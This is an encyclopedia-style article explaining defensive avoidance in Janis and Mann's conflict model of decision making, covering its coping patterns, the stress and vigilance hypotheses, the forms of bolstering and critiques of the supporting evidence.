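# Defensive avoidance in Janis and Mann's conflict model of decision making under threat

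## Why a difficult decision is itself a source of stress

The conflict model of decision making, from social psychology, describes how people choose when they could lose something they value. Irving Janis and Leon Mann set it out most fully in their 1977 book *Decision Making*. They held that a hard decision is itself a source of stress, and that this stress affects how well people think. People barely examine their options under very little stress, examine them badly under severe stress, and think most carefully when stress is moderate. Defensive avoidance, one of the model's five coping patterns, occurs when a person who has lost hope of finding a better option escapes the stress by avoiding reminders of the danger.

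The model is used in discussions of artificial intelligence because some warnings about AI are very serious, extending to the loss of human control over it. Every response to these warnings also has drawbacks, since slowing development forgoes benefits and gives rivals an advantage, while continuing leaves the danger unchanged.

### Conflict, stress and consequential decisions

Janis and Mann define decisional conflict as "simultaneous opposing tendencies" within one individual to accept and to reject a course of action. Tait (1986) quotes this definition in *Strategic Organizational Decisions and Stress*, a thesis that tested the model on company executives. For example, a patient whose surgeon recommends an operation may lean towards consenting because she wants the tumour out, and at the same time lean against it because she dreads the anaesthetic and the weeks without pay.

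According to *Decision-Making and the Alternative Five Factor Personality Model*, people facing a difficult decision hesitate, vacillate, feel uncertain and show signs of emotional stress whenever the decision becomes the focus of attention. They also worry about material and social losses, and about their reputation and self-esteem if the choice goes wrong. This last worry is peculiar to decisions. Someone who ignores a flood warning and loses their house, for example, has to live with having chosen to stay as well as with the loss.

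The term "decisional conflict" has since taken on a different meaning in medicine. *Item response theory analysis and properties of decisional conflict scales* recounts that it entered nursing's standard list of diagnoses in 1988, defined as uncertainty about which course to take when the options involve risk, loss or a challenge to one's values. The patient may be quite sure that she ought to have the operation and still be torn about having it. She then has a lot of conflict in Janis and Mann's sense but rather little in the nurses' sense.

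Janis and Mann use "stress" as a general name for the unpleasant emotional states that threatening events evoke. Decisional stress is the kind that comes from having to make a choice that threatens important goals. The model makes two assumptions about how much of it a person feels. First, stress increases with the number of goals the person expects to go unmet and the importance of the needs behind them. Second, when a new threat or opportunity makes someone consider changing course, stress increases with their commitment to the present one. Suppose two neighbours own similar houses on a flood plain and hear the same warning, but one has told the whole street for years that she will never leave. Both face the same loss from the flood, but the model predicts more stress for her because leaving would also mean going back on her word.

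These assumptions let a researcher predict whether stress should rise or fall, but the researcher still has to measure it. In *Understanding the Impact of Emotional Stress on Crisis Decision Making*, Sawatzky (2022) argues that the model is circular because Janis and Mann infer a policymaker's stress from the deliberation itself. Stress is supposed to explain why leaders deliberate poorly, but the deliberation is also the analyst's evidence that they were under stress. He proposes a separate measure based on cognitive complexity, which is roughly the number of distinctions a person draws and how far he or she connects them. The objection is fair against historical case studies but weaker against experiments that record the pulse.

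Janis and Mann restricted the model to consequential decisions, meaning those that evoke "some degree of concern or anxiety" that the decision maker will miss an objective or suffer losses too heavy to bear. The loss may fall on the decision maker or on a group he or she belongs to. Awareness of a single mildly worrisome consequence is enough, so the model covers routine executive decisions as well as flight from a burning building. Ramon Aldag, who reviewed the book in 1980, doubted that the model applied so broadly. In a passage that Tait quotes, he wrote that almost all the solid evidence came from situations such as major surgery, draft resistance and evacuation before a flood, which are much more stressful than anything managers typically face.

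### Hot cognition and two rival theories

Thoughts about a consequential decision are "hot" cognitions, a term Janis and Mann took from the Yale psychologist Robert Abelson. *From “Hot” and “Cold” Cognition to New Directions in Cognitive Science*, a column from the Association for Psychological Science, traces the term to a 1963 chapter by Abelson and explains that hot cognition is laden with emotion, while cold cognition is neutral or logical. Janis and Mann ranked decisions from hot to cold. Disasters produce red-hot cognitions, everyday executive decisions fall somewhere in the middle, and the hypothetical choices that researchers give college students in questionnaires are at the cold end. The ranking was also a criticism of their own field because, as Tait points out, decision researchers claimed to be interested in important choices but mostly studied hypothetical ones.

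The leading theory of choice since the Second World War had been expected utility. It describes a person who knows the options, attaches to each possible outcome *x* a utility *U*(*x*), meaning what that outcome is worth to him or her, and a probability *p*, and then picks the option with the largest value of

EU = p₁U(x₁) + p₂U(x₂) + … + pₙU(xₙ),

where the probabilities add up to one. Utility differs from money. Daniel Bernoulli proposed in 1738 that the utility of wealth grows as its logarithm, and on that assumption the step from $5 to $10 is worth about seventy times as much as the step from $505 to $510. In a later version of the theory, the probabilities are the person's own degrees of belief, which allows it to cover events that happen only once, such as a nuclear war.

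By the 1970s, there was already evidence against the theory as a description of behaviour. Howard Kunreuther and colleagues asked homeowners in flood plains and earthquake zones how likely they thought a disaster was, how much they would lose in one and what insurance cost. Tait reports that between 30 and 40 percent of them had acted against what their own answers implied.

Herbert Simon had offered a different account in 1947. He argued that rationality is bounded because people have limited memory, attention, time and money. Instead of surveying every option, they "satisfice", or settle for one that is good enough. Someone looking for a flat, for example, sets a maximum rent and commute, views flats one at a time, and signs for the first that meets both limits. This does not guarantee the best flat, but it is sensible for someone who cannot see them all.

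Janis and Mann accepted much of this but disagreed about why searches end early. Simon's flat-hunter stops because looking takes effort and the flat is good enough. A frightened patient may stop reading about her operation because she finds it unbearable, even though she has the time, leaflets and intelligence to continue. Expected utility theory could in principle treat her fear as an outcome with a low value, but the fear would then be just another input to a calm calculation. In the conflict model, fear changes how she calculates. Extra time and clearer information ought therefore to help someone who is short of both, but may do little for someone who is avoiding the subject.

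Janis and Mann's book returned the emphasis to motive when psychologists were increasingly studying errors of reasoning. In *Behavioral Decision Theory*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1977) reviewed the previous five years of research and found psychologists turning away from the view of people as good intuitive statisticians and towards the mental short cuts that lead them astray. They noted that some colleagues now ranked faults in information processing alongside motivational conflicts as causes of human troubles.

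### From surgical patients to the 1977 book

The idea that people under threat are pulled in two directions predates the work of both Janis and Mann. Roth and Cohen (1986), in *Approach, Avoidance, and Coping With Stress*, trace it to Freud's theory of defence, Neal Miller's behavioural studies of conflict and Kurt Lewin. According to Tait, Lewin was also the first to analyse decision making as a psychological conflict.

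Janis came to the subject by studying surgical patients. He complained that laboratory experiments on stress exposed people to threats that were far too brief, and that field studies of disasters were weak where experiments were strong. Surgery was a real danger that was scheduled in advance. In the work behind *Psychological stress* (1958), he followed 30 surgical patients closely and saw a striking relation between their fear before the operation and how well they bore stress after it. He then tested the relation in a second study with a much larger group. He also had the records of a woman who needed leg surgery while she was in psychoanalysis with him.

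*Preoperative and Postoperative Psychological Factors in Recovery from Surgery* (Jacobsen, 1983) summarises Janis's finding that patients with moderate fear before surgery adjusted best. Most of those who had shown little fear became angry, resentful and uncooperative during convalescence, and those who had shown a great deal were timid about their treatment and preoccupied with their health. Janis proposed that moderate fear sets off the "work of worrying", in which the patient rehearses what is coming, asks questions to fill the gaps and prepares some reassurance in advance. In the later conflict model, moderate stress similarly produces the most careful decisions.

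The curve has not held up well. Jacobsen lists five studies from the 1970s that used patients' own reports of anxiety and worry. They generally found a straight line, in which the patients most frightened before surgery were the most upset after it. One of them, *Contribution of emotional and instrumental response processes in adaptation to surgery* (1971), by Johnson, Leventhal and Dabbs, followed 62 women and also found that fear beforehand had no relation to speed of recovery or painkiller doses. Stephen Auerbach did find the curve in 1973, but only by defining fear as the rise in a patient's anxiety above its level after the operation. Jacobsen examined 32 men before and after hernia repairs and found the straight line again. The men who sought the most information and expected a hard recovery also reported more pain and distress.

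Richard Lazarus and Frances Cohen found in 1973 that well-informed surgical patients stayed longer in hospital. This is awkward for a theory that recommends vigilance, though perhaps less so than it seems, because a patient on the eve of a hernia repair has usually made the decision already. Lazarus and Cohen suggested that the well-informed patients were trying to master a situation in which they could do little. Worry may be useful only when people still have a choice to make, and merely unpleasant otherwise. The surgical studies mostly looked at patients who had no choice left.

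A year after his book on surgery, Janis published *Decisional conflicts* (1959), a theoretical article about conflict within a person facing a choice, in a journal mainly concerned with conflict between groups and states. The other main source was research by psychologists and sociologists on how people react to warnings of approaching tornadoes, floods, earthquakes, air raids, radiation poisoning and severe illness. Janis himself had written in 1951 about civilians under bombing. Such a warning forces a person to decide whether to stay or go, and either choice may prove a mistake.

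Janis and Mann brought these strands together in a 1976 article in *American Scientist*, "Coping with Decisional Conflict". *Emergency Decision Making*, published in June 1977, applied the analysis to disaster warnings, and their book of the same year extended it to every consequential decision. The model thus began with people in immediate physical danger, so it was natural for Aldag to worry about how widely it applies.

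### Does having to choose raise the pulse?

The conflict model assumes that having to make a decision is stressful in itself. Mann, Janis and Ruth Chaplin tested this assumption in 1969 by asking college students to choose between two unpleasant experiences, a noxious taste and a loud noise. They measured each student's heart rate near the start of the session, in the period before the decision, during the decision and after the debriefing. Heart rate was highest while the students were announcing their choice and dropped after the debriefing, in which they learned that they would not have to go through with either experience. Janis and Mann concluded that the demand for a decision acts as a stressor.

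Tait objects that the result has an equally plausible explanation: the students expected something unpleasant, and that threat could have raised their heart rates whether or not they had a choice. The timing doesn't show which explanation is right, because the taste or noise was also drawing near when the students announced their choices, and the debriefing removed both the decision and the threat. Separating the two would require a comparison group that faced the same taste or noise without being asked to choose.

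In two similar experiments, Fleischer (1968) had people choose between two foods they disliked, and Jones and Johnson (1973) offered a choice of drug doses with various unpleasant side effects. The researchers recorded finger pulse continuously and found that stress began to fall before the debriefing, so relief at a reprieve cannot fully explain the fall. But in both experiments, stress also kept rising for a while after the decision. If the pressure to choose were the only cause, stress should have started to ease once the choice was made. Second thoughts or the approach of the food or drug might explain the delay.

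Better evidence against Tait's explanation comes from choices that involve nothing unpleasant. *Mutual inclusivity improves decision-making by smoothing out choice’s competitive edge*, a later paper on how to make choosing easier, cites research in which people feel conflict even when every option is good, and feel more of it as the number of options grows. The paper attributes this conflict to having to give up one option to take another. This agrees with Janis and Mann's assumption about goals, since each good option given up is an unmet goal. However, being torn between dishes on a lunch menu is only mildly stressful, and these studies do not show how much the choosing adds to the fear when every option is dangerous.

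## The four questions and the five coping patterns

Janis and Mann held that what people do under decisional stress depends on how they answer four questions. Janis and Mann used the questions in their article on disaster warnings, and their book presents them as a flow chart. A warning or some other sign of danger prompts the questions, and the person takes them in a fixed order:

| Question | If the answer is "no" | If the answer is "maybe" or "yes" |
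|---|---|---|
| Are the risks serious if I do not change? | Unconflicted adherence | Go on to the next question |
| Are the risks serious if I do change? | Unconflicted change | Go on to the next question |
| Is it realistic to hope for a better solution? | Defensive avoidance | Go on to the next question |
| Is there enough time to search and deliberate? | Hypervigilance | Vigilance |

The chart, which Tait reproduces, treats "maybe" the same as "yes". People are therefore in conflict if they merely suspect that both staying and changing are dangerous, and a faint hope of finding a way out is enough to keep them looking. Each of the four defective patterns begins with a confident "no", so the model predicts that someone who is unsure about everything will end up vigilant, which is rather optimistic.

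Reports of likely losses affect the answers to the two questions about risk. Signs of more information or unused sources of help affect the answer about hope of finding a better solution, and news of a deadline affects the answer about time. Janis and Mann held that personality and experience of similar decisions could also affect the answers, although neither appears in the chart.

The answers are beliefs, so they can be wrong. A family that mistakenly thinks its house is above flood level will answer the first question the same way as a family on a hill, and both will stay where they are. An official who knows that the water is two days away cannot assume that residents will act as if they had two days.

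### One household, five patterns

Suppose a couple live beside a river with the woman's elderly father, who is bedridden and needs oxygen. On Tuesday morning, the radio warns that the river may flood their ground floor by Thursday evening. Staying could kill him, but so could the drive to a cousin's spare room on high ground across the valley. The couple have not yet rung the council's helpline.

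This couple would answer "yes" to all four questions, so the model predicts vigilance, which means searching thoroughly for options and weighing them in a balanced way before choosing. They ring the helpline to ask about an ambulance and ask his doctor how he would cope with a journey. They also find out how high the water could come, in case they can move his bed upstairs instead. Changing one fact about their situation at a time produces each of the other patterns.

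Suppose first that the house stands well above the highest flood on record. The couple see no serious risk in staying, so they carry on as before without considering other options. This pattern is called unconflicted adherence. Sage (1981) also calls it inertia in *Behavioral and Organizational Considerations in the Design of Information Systems and Processes*, a survey for engineers who build computer systems that support decisions.

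If the house is beside the river again but the father is fit enough to travel, staying is still dangerous but leaving no longer seems to be. The couple adopt the most obvious new course, driving to the cousin's, without comparing it with anything else. This is unconflicted change. Their choice may work out well, but they have not considered whether the valley road floods before the house does.

In the next version the father is bedridden again, and the helpline has told the couple that every ambulance is taken. They conclude that nobody can help and no longer expect to find anything better than the two terrible options they can see, so they turn off the radio and talk about something else. This is defensive avoidance. They may put the decision off, leave it to the doctor, or persuade themselves that the river never comes up that far. They have stopped looking for a better option, even though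 they still have two days and moving the bed upstairs might have saved him.

Finally, suppose the helpline might still send an ambulance, but the warning comes forty minutes before the water. The couple ring the number and hang up before anyone answers. They start to carry the father upstairs, change their minds, and drive off along the valley road without his oxygen. This is hypervigilance, a hurried and anxious search in which people seize on the first apparent escape because time seems too short. Despite its name, it is not an especially strong form of vigilance. In a passage in *Regulating Emotions during Difficult Multiattribute Decision Making*, Mann and colleagues call it a "panic-like" state in which the person vacillates between unpleasant alternatives. The pattern includes both the wavering and the sudden choice. The couple cannot settle on anything until one option looks like a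 way out, and then they take it without considering the consequences.

Janis and Mann classed every pattern except vigilance as defective. The term describes how people reach a decision, and a poor procedure can still lead to a good result. It therefore applies even to the couple in the house on high ground, who would gain little from two days of research into ambulances. Sage similarly argues that the simple rules people learn from experience are often good enough in familiar surroundings, but that people keep using them after the surroundings change. His example is the habit of putting one more animal on the common, which did little harm when settlers had a new continent to graze but does a great deal of harm on crowded land. The couple's confidence would be a mistake of this kind if new building upstream had made the old flood records a poor guide.

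### What a vigilant decision involves

Janis and Mann listed seven things that vigilant people do before they commit themselves:

1. They consider a wide range of options.
2. They take account of everything they want from the decision and of the values at stake in it.
3. They carefully weigh what they know about the costs, risks and benefits of each option.
4. They search hard for new information that would help them judge the options.
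5. They correctly understand and use new information and expert advice, even when it counts against the option they first preferred.
6. They go back over the good and bad consequences of every known option before choosing, including options that they had ruled out.
7. They plan in detail how to carry out their choice, and what to do if the risks they know about materialise.

Some of these requirements are easy to overlook. The couple by the river obviously want to keep the father alive, but he may also have said that he never wants to go back into hospital, and the second requirement means they should take this into account. If they had dismissed moving him upstairs because the staircase is narrow, under the sixth they would reconsider it once they learned how long an ambulance would take. Under the seventh, they would pack spare oxygen in case the ambulance got stuck.

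Janis and Mann suggested rating each requirement on a scale, perhaps from zero to ten, and did not expect people to meet the whole list perfectly. A decision could be strong on information and weak on planning. They also judged each person against that person's own best performance, so an exhausted couple with no medical training can be vigilant if they make full use of the abilities they have.

Vigilance is less demanding than perfectly rational calculation but much more demanding than Simon's satisficing. Janis and Mann acknowledged that four of their requirements overlap with the standards for finding the best possible option: considering many options, taking account of all objectives, weighing consequences and re-examining them. They called vigilance "quasi-optimizing" because their versions of these requirements are less strict.

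The list does not include a rule for making the final choice. Tait points out that it is unclear how vigilant people get from weighing the options to selecting one. The couple could score each option on safety, comfort and the father's wishes, weight the scores by importance and add them up, but they could also meet all seven requirements without arithmetic. Two equally vigilant couples might therefore make different choices. Janis and Mann claimed only that vigilant people have a better chance of getting what they wanted, sticking to their decision and being satisfied with it.

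### How the defective patterns differ

Janis and Mann also compared the five patterns on these requirements. Their comparison has eight rows because they separated weighing the consequences of the present course from weighing those of the alternatives. An entry of "sometimes" means that the person's performance fluctuates.

| What the person does before choosing | Unconflicted adherence | Unconflicted change | Defensive avoidance | Hypervigilance | Vigilance |
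|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Considers many options | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Considers all objectives | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Weighs the present course carefully | No | Yes | No | Sometimes | Yes |
| Weighs the alternatives carefully | No | No | No | Sometimes | Yes |
| Searches thoroughly for information | No | No | No | Sometimes | Yes |
| Takes in new information without bias | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
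| Re-examines the consequences | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Plans for carrying out the choice and for setbacks | No | No | No | No | Yes |

Unconflicted adherence and defensive avoidance differ in only one row, the response to new information. The couple on high ground and the couple who have lost hope both fail to look for options, weigh them or make plans. A visitor on Wednesday evening would find both couples at home, doing nothing about the river, and could tell them apart only by bringing news. If a dam had failed upstream, the couple on high ground would take this in and reconsider, whereas the couple who had lost hope would change the subject or explain the news away.

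Unconflicted adherence and unconflicted change also differ in one row, because people who abandon their present course have judged it too dangerous. Hypervigilance differs from defensive avoidance only in the three rows marked "sometimes". When a hypervigilant person fails on all three, the two columns are identical. The columns can match even though one couple is rushing about and the other has turned off the radio, because the eight rows record how well people deliberate, and both couples deliberate badly.

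Tait concluded that the behaviours associated with the four defective patterns were "practically indistinguishable". In her survey of executives, she therefore gave up testing all five patterns and compared more vigilant decisions with less vigilant ones. This was sensible for a questionnaire about how a company had chosen a factory site. Her conclusion is too strong for studies in which researchers can give people new information, watch what they do with it, and ask them why they stopped looking. The definitions of the patterns depend on these reasons, since someone who sees no danger and someone who sees no hope may do the same thing.

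### Stress and the inverted U

So far the patterns depend on beliefs about risk, hope and time. Janis and Mann connected them to stress through three assumptions:

- When a conflict is severe because every option carries serious risks, people who lose hope of finding anything better than the least objectionable option will avoid reminders of the threat.
- When a conflict is severe, signs of danger are prominent and people expect to run out of time, their stress stays extremely high and hypervigilance is more likely to become their main response.
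- When a threat causes moderate stress, people examine their options carefully and try to work out a good solution, provided they expect to find a satisfactory one.

A paraphrase can easily omit the loss of hope of finding a better option. In Sage's version, people turn to defensive avoidance when they fail to identify anything better than the least objectionable option. But a couple who have spent an hour phoning for an ambulance without finding one still have hope if they expect someone to ring back, and Janis and Mann would expect them to keep looking.

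Tait condenses the assumptions into one hypothesis, that careful thinking peaks at moderate stress. Plotted against stress, careful thinking forms an inverted U. People under very little stress have no reason to search, so they carry on as before or make the obvious change. Under severe stress, they avoid the problem or rush into a decision.

Janis and Mann suggested that in hypervigilance, strong emotion also makes people less able to think. They cited, among other studies, a 1959 paper by J. A. Easterbrook, which Tait summarises as indicating that high arousal is most disruptive in tasks that involve many cues. Choosing between several dangerous options is such a task. The couple, who have to keep track of the depth of the water, the state of the road, the father's breathing and the oxygen supply, forget the oxygen.

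Some accounts of the model leave out the effects of low stress. Gendler, Birk and colleagues (2022), in *Vigilance in the Decision-Making Process Regarding Termination of Pregnancy Following Prenatal Diagnosis*, write that all four defective patterns come into effect in a state of extreme tension. In the flow chart, however, unconflicted adherence and unconflicted change belong to people who see no serious risk in what they are about to do. Calming them down would not help them think more carefully, because they would first need a reason to worry, which people who are avoiding the subject already have.

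The inverted U is also much simpler than the flow chart, because it relates careful thinking only to stress, while the chart has four questions. The couple who have lost hope and the couple with forty minutes left are both under severe stress, but they behave differently, and the curve does not explain why. Moderate stress is not sufficient for vigilance either, because the third assumption applies only to people who expect to find a satisfactory solution. Janis and Mann's assumptions do not cover someone who is moderately stressed but does not expect to find one.

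According to Tait, the answers to the four questions determine the level of stress, which determines the coping pattern. On this reading, the couple who could still get an ambulance are less stressed than the couple who have lost hope, even though their fathers are in the same danger. A researcher who frightens people and then measures how carefully they think therefore tests the curve but not necessarily the chart. To test the chart, the researcher would need to keep the danger the same and change what people believe about help or time.

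The assumptions also don't specify how much stress counts as moderate. If people in a study think more carefully as their stress rises, a defender of the model can say that none of them had reached the peak, or that all of them had passed it if they think less carefully. To get a result that could count against the curve, researchers would need people whose stress ranged from almost none to severe, as well as the separate measure of stress that Sawatzky called for.

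### Cases that do not fit the chart

Suppose every ambulance is taken and the water is forty minutes away, so the couple have neither hope nor time. The question about hope comes first in the chart, and their answer of "no" leads to defensive avoidance regardless of the deadline. Janis and Mann's second assumption instead predicts hypervigilance when signs of danger are prominent and time is short. That is more plausible here, because a flood would be hard to ignore with water coming up the drive. The couple might avoid the subject while the curtains are drawn and the radio is off, then panic when water comes under the door.

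This case also shows that the definitions overlap, because Tait describes hypervigilant people as beginning to lose hope of finding a solution in time, and hopelessness is also part of defensive avoidance. The overlap largely disappears if the question about hope is whether a better option could be found at all, regardless of the deadline. A couple who think an ambulance would come if they had another hour would then be hypervigilant, while a couple who think nobody would come however long they waited would be showing defensive avoidance. In practice, frightened people may not separate these beliefs clearly.

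People can also move from one pattern to another as their answers change. The couple might ignore the first bulletin on Tuesday because they think the house is safe (adherence). When the forecast worsens on Wednesday, they start telephoning for help (vigilance). By evening, after a dozen useless calls, they have given up and turned off the radio (avoidance). On Thursday they wake to the sound of water and run for the car (hypervigilance). Their vigilance contributed to their avoidance, because their careful search convinced them that there was no better option to find.

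The model allows for this because Janis and Mann wrote of the pattern that becomes dominant, which means others can occur alongside it. But the mixture makes a decision harder to study afterwards. If the couple described their week in a single questionnaire, they might report a lot of searching and a lot of avoidance, and a researcher who averaged the answers would conclude that they had been moderately vigilant throughout.

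A little evidence suggests how two of the responses to distress are related. *Regulating Emotions during Difficult Multiattribute Decision Making* measured how far participants facing a difficult choice adjusted their judgements to favour one option before choosing it. Those who adjusted their judgements more found the decision less difficult and described themselves as less hypervigilant, with a correlation of −0.31 between adjustment and hypervigilance. Perhaps people who cannot make an option look better are left with their distress. However, hypervigilance was the only one of several personal characteristics to show a significant correlation, so this may be a chance result. The study also compared different people, so it does not show anyone moving from one pattern to another.

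Other people never reach the first question. *The Protective Action Decision Model* (Lindell and Perry, 2012) describes how people respond to environmental hazards, and it begins earlier than Janis and Mann's account. Before people can decide anything, they have to receive a warning, pay attention to it and understand it. Someone who sleeps through the siren, or takes it for a test, stays at home just like the couple on high ground. But this person has not judged the risk to be small, so does not belong under unconflicted adherence, and might need only a louder siren.

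Lindell and Perry also caution that few people go through every step of such a model in order. A highly credible source may get people to comply at once. If a police officer knocks on the door and tells the couple to leave, they may do so because they were told to, without considering any of the four questions. From outside, this would look like unconflicted change, since they adopt a new course without comparing it with others, even though they may be terrified of what the journey will do to the father.

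The most difficult case is someone who fully understands the danger but does not think there is a choice to make. Gendler and colleagues studied 120 couples at an Israeli children's hospital who had learned that the fetus had a heart defect requiring surgery. Two to four weeks after the diagnosis, each partner separately completed a questionnaire based on the seven requirements for vigilance. Total scores ran from 0 to 21, and the researchers counted 15 or more as a good decision process. The 69 people who chose to end the pregnancy scored 18.5 on average, while the 171 who chose to continue scored 10.2. Of those who chose to continue, 47 had decided on the day of the diagnosis. Fifty-nine percent of this group of 171 looked for no further information about the defect, compared with 25 percent of those who chose termination.

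The researchers describe the quick decisions to continue as non-vigilant and ineffective. This may be right for parents who would have considered a termination if they had stopped to think. But parents whose religion rules it out have little reason to compare the options, and a low score does not mean that they have neglected anything. This explanation is compatible with the finding that the odds of a vigilant process were about two and a half times as high for secular participants as for others. Most participants had also decided before they completed the questionnaire, and those who had chosen termination may have had more need to remember the decision as careful.

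The flow chart has no suitable place for parents who never regarded termination as an option. Unconflicted adherence does not fit them, because they know that a baby who needs heart surgery is in serious danger. If they also see no hope of a better solution, the chart leads to defensive avoidance, even though they may be thinking about the operation constantly and asking the surgeon everything they can. They are also not in decisional conflict about a termination in Janis and Mann's sense, because they have no inclination to accept one.

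## Procrastination, buck-passing and bolstering

Defensive avoidance takes three forms among people who face a decision but have lost hope of finding a better option. In procrastination, they put the decision off. In buck-passing, they shift responsibility for it to someone else. In bolstering, they settle on the least objectionable option and, in Tait's paraphrase, distort what they know about it by exaggerating its good consequences and minimising its bad ones. Each form makes the decision less stressful without giving the person any new information about the options.

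### What decides between the three forms

In their 1977 book, Janis and Mann argued that the form defensive avoidance takes depends on whether a deadline presses and whether someone else can take the responsibility. People procrastinate when they can put the decision off without much immediate risk. If a deadline rules this out, they pass the decision to someone else. If nobody else can take it, they have to choose for themselves, so they bolster their choice.

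A man has an aneurysm, a bulge in the main artery of his abdomen. It may burst without surgery, but his heart is weak and he may die during the operation. Two surgeons have told him there is no safer treatment, and he believes them. If the hospital has set no deadline, he puts the surgeon's letter in a drawer and says he will think about it after the summer. If the hospital needs an answer by Friday, he asks his daughter to decide. If she refuses, he turns the operation down and starts telling people that aneurysms hardly ever burst.

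Procrastination probably comes first because it takes the least effort. Decision makers don't have to persuade themselves of anything or find anyone to help them. It is also the least stable form of defensive avoidance, since a deadline may appear at any time. The same person could go through all three forms in a week.

A deadline has this effect only on people who have given up hope of finding a better option. In the flow chart, those who still have hope become hypervigilant instead.

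Some evidence suggests that conflict makes people delay decisions. Buttlar, Pauer and van Harreveld (2025), in *The model of ambivalent choice and dissonant commitment*, describe a 2016 study by Durso and colleagues in which participants had to decide whether to promote or fire a co-worker. Participants with mixed feelings about the co-worker were keener to delay the decision, and took longer over it, than those whose feelings were all positive or all negative. This fits Janis and Mann's model, but it doesn't show that the participants had lost hope. They may have needed more time to weigh good reasons on both sides.

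Findings on accountability seem to conflict about what people do when they cannot pass a decision on. In a 1979 experiment by Fox and Staw, people put the most additional resources into a failing policy when their jobs were insecure and they had to answer to a sceptical board of directors. That looks like bolstering by people who could not escape responsibility. But Tait describes experiments from 1979 in which McAllister, Mitchell and Beach gave students business problems to solve. In one, the half who expected to defend their answers in front of their peers chose more analytical methods.

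The conflict model can explain the difference. The students had no earlier mistake to defend and could expect careful analysis to produce a good answer, whereas the managers of a failing policy had only unpleasant options. This explanation, however, comes after the fact. To test it, a researcher would have to hold people equally responsible for a decision and vary only whether they expected to find a good option.

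A person's situation can also change while they put off a decision. The meta-analysis *Decision avoidance and post-decision regret* gives the example of tenants who never choose an energy supplier. They usually stay with the landlord's supplier, but their terms can change when a fixed-term tariff runs out. The man's aneurysm may also grow while the letter is in the drawer. Roth and Cohen cite a 1970 study by Katz and colleagues in which people who coped by avoidance delayed diagnosis of possible breast cancer, which reduced their chances of effective treatment if they had it.

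Later researchers have mostly classified avoidance by what people do. The meta-analysis covers five strategies. Deferring a choice and delegating it resemble procrastination and buck-passing. The other three are keeping things as they are, choosing whatever requires no action, and turning down an opportunity after missing a better one. This classification is easier to apply than Janis and Mann's because an observer doesn't need to know why someone kept the same car, for example. It also includes behaviour that has nothing to do with fear. One of its examples is the drinkers who stuck with the original Coca-Cola in 1985 although the new formula had done better in blind tests, very few of whom were probably in despair about the choice.

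Keeping things as they are can be a way of coping. *Choosing to avoid*, an article on emotionally difficult purchases, considers car buyers who must decide how much safety to give up for other benefits. It proposes that an option such as keeping their present car spares them from confronting that trade-off and its possible bad consequences. In Janis and Mann's terms, a buyer who keeps the old car "for now" is procrastinating, and one who decides it is perfectly safe after all is bolstering.

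### How people bolster

Janis and Mann's account of bolstering goes beyond talking up an option's advantages. They described six tactics, some of which distort the consequences of the choice and others the person's own part in it. The man with the aneurysm could use any of them:

- **Exaggerating the favourable consequences.** He says that without the operation he will have the best summer of his life.
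- **Minimising the unfavourable consequences.** He tells his daughter that aneurysms don't burst in people who walk every day.
- **Denying unpleasant feelings.** He insists that the whole business has never bothered him.
- **Exaggerating how remote the commitment is.** If he has agreed to the operation instead, he says that it is ages away and he can always cancel, although the hospital expects him in a fortnight.
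- **Minimising social surveillance.** He assumes that his family will never find out what the surgeons recommended.
- **Minimising personal responsibility.** He says that anyone with a heart like his would have had no choice.

The last tactic is close to buck-passing, but the man has made the decision himself instead of leaving it to someone else, and he tells himself that he had no say.

People also protect a bolstered belief from contrary opinions and facts. Morabito (1983), in *Stress and the Decision Making Process*, a student essay based largely on the book, describes how they do this. They seek out friends who agree with them and avoid those who don't. They collect supporting information, ignore the rest, and may misread what they cannot ignore. The man might remember that the surgeon called the aneurysm "stable" but forget that she was describing only the last three months.

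Morabito adds that people who bolster usually feel little stress until unfavourable information reaches them, and then become alarmed. If this is right, asking people how stressed they were is an unreliable way to test the model. A man who has convinced himself that he is safe will report little stress, so a researcher would group him with people who never saw a danger. The researcher would then attribute his poor thinking to very low stress, when under the model it results from severe stress. Measuring his stress before he settled on an option, or while he listened to bad news, would give a better idea of how much he is coping with.

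Bolstering also differs from ordinary optimism because it distorts the comparison in favour of one option. An optimistic man may underestimate the risk of a burst aneurysm because he underestimates most risks, including those of the operation. If a man who had been bolstering his refusal of surgery decided to have it after all, the model predicts that he would start to see the surgery as safe and the aneurysm as dangerous.

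### Bolstering and cognitive dissonance

Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, published in 1957, already explained why people talk up what they have chosen. Dissonance is the discomfort people feel when their beliefs conflict with each other or with their behaviour, and they try to reduce it. In a 1959 experiment by Festinger and Carlsmith, people who had said that a boring task was fun later reported liking it more. Jack Brehm had similarly found in 1956 that after people chose between two options, they liked the chosen one more and the rejected one less.

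People reduce dissonance with much the same tactics they use for bolstering. According to Buttlar and colleagues, Festinger listed changing one of the conflicting beliefs, adding beliefs that support the behaviour, and trivialising the conflict, and later researchers added denying responsibility. An observer who heard the man say that aneurysms hardly ever burst could not tell whether dissonance theory or the conflict model explained his remark.

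The theories differ about when and why this happens. By 1964, Festinger held that dissonance arises especially after people commit to a course of action, because until then they are in conflict but have no decision to justify. Janis and Mann argued that distortion can begin earlier, because people use it to escape the stress of choosing between bad options. On their account, the man may play down the danger on Wednesday so that he can bear to give an answer on Friday. According to the later form of dissonance theory, he would weigh the options fairly until Friday and start justifying his answer afterwards.

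The two theories also differ on the role of hope. In the conflict model, people have no need to bolster while they expect to learn something that might improve their options. In dissonance theory, bolstering depends on whether they have committed themselves to a choice.

#### Distortion before the choice

Mann, Janis and Chaplin tested this in their 1969 heart-rate experiment, in which students chose between a noxious taste and a loud noise. The experimenters led some students to expect more information before they chose and told others there would be none. The students rated both experiences before announcing a choice. Those who expected no more information tended to bolster, widening the gap in their ratings between the experience they preferred and the other. Those who were waiting for information did this much less.

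Tait summarises the result as showing that bolstering "can occur before commitment to the choice", contrary to dissonance theory. The result is also consistent with Janis and Mann's claim about hope, since the students who bolstered had nothing more to wait for.

A defender of dissonance theory could reply that students may decide privately some time before they announce their choice. A student who has privately chosen the noise might well start justifying that decision at once. The difference between the groups doesn't rule this out, because students who expected more information also had a good reason to put off deciding. The experiment therefore shows that people distort their judgements before they publicly commit themselves, but it is less clear that they do so before they have decided.

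Later research supports Janis and Mann's view that bolstering can begin before a decision. Buttlar and colleagues review studies of ambivalence, which means having both positive and negative feelings about something, and conclude that people often start changing their evaluations before they choose. People also tend to look for information that supports the side they already lean towards. In *Regulating Emotions during Difficult Multiattribute Decision Making*, the participants who adjusted their judgements also did so before choosing. Buttlar and colleagues still expect more bias after a decision, because a commitment is usually harder to change than an attitude.

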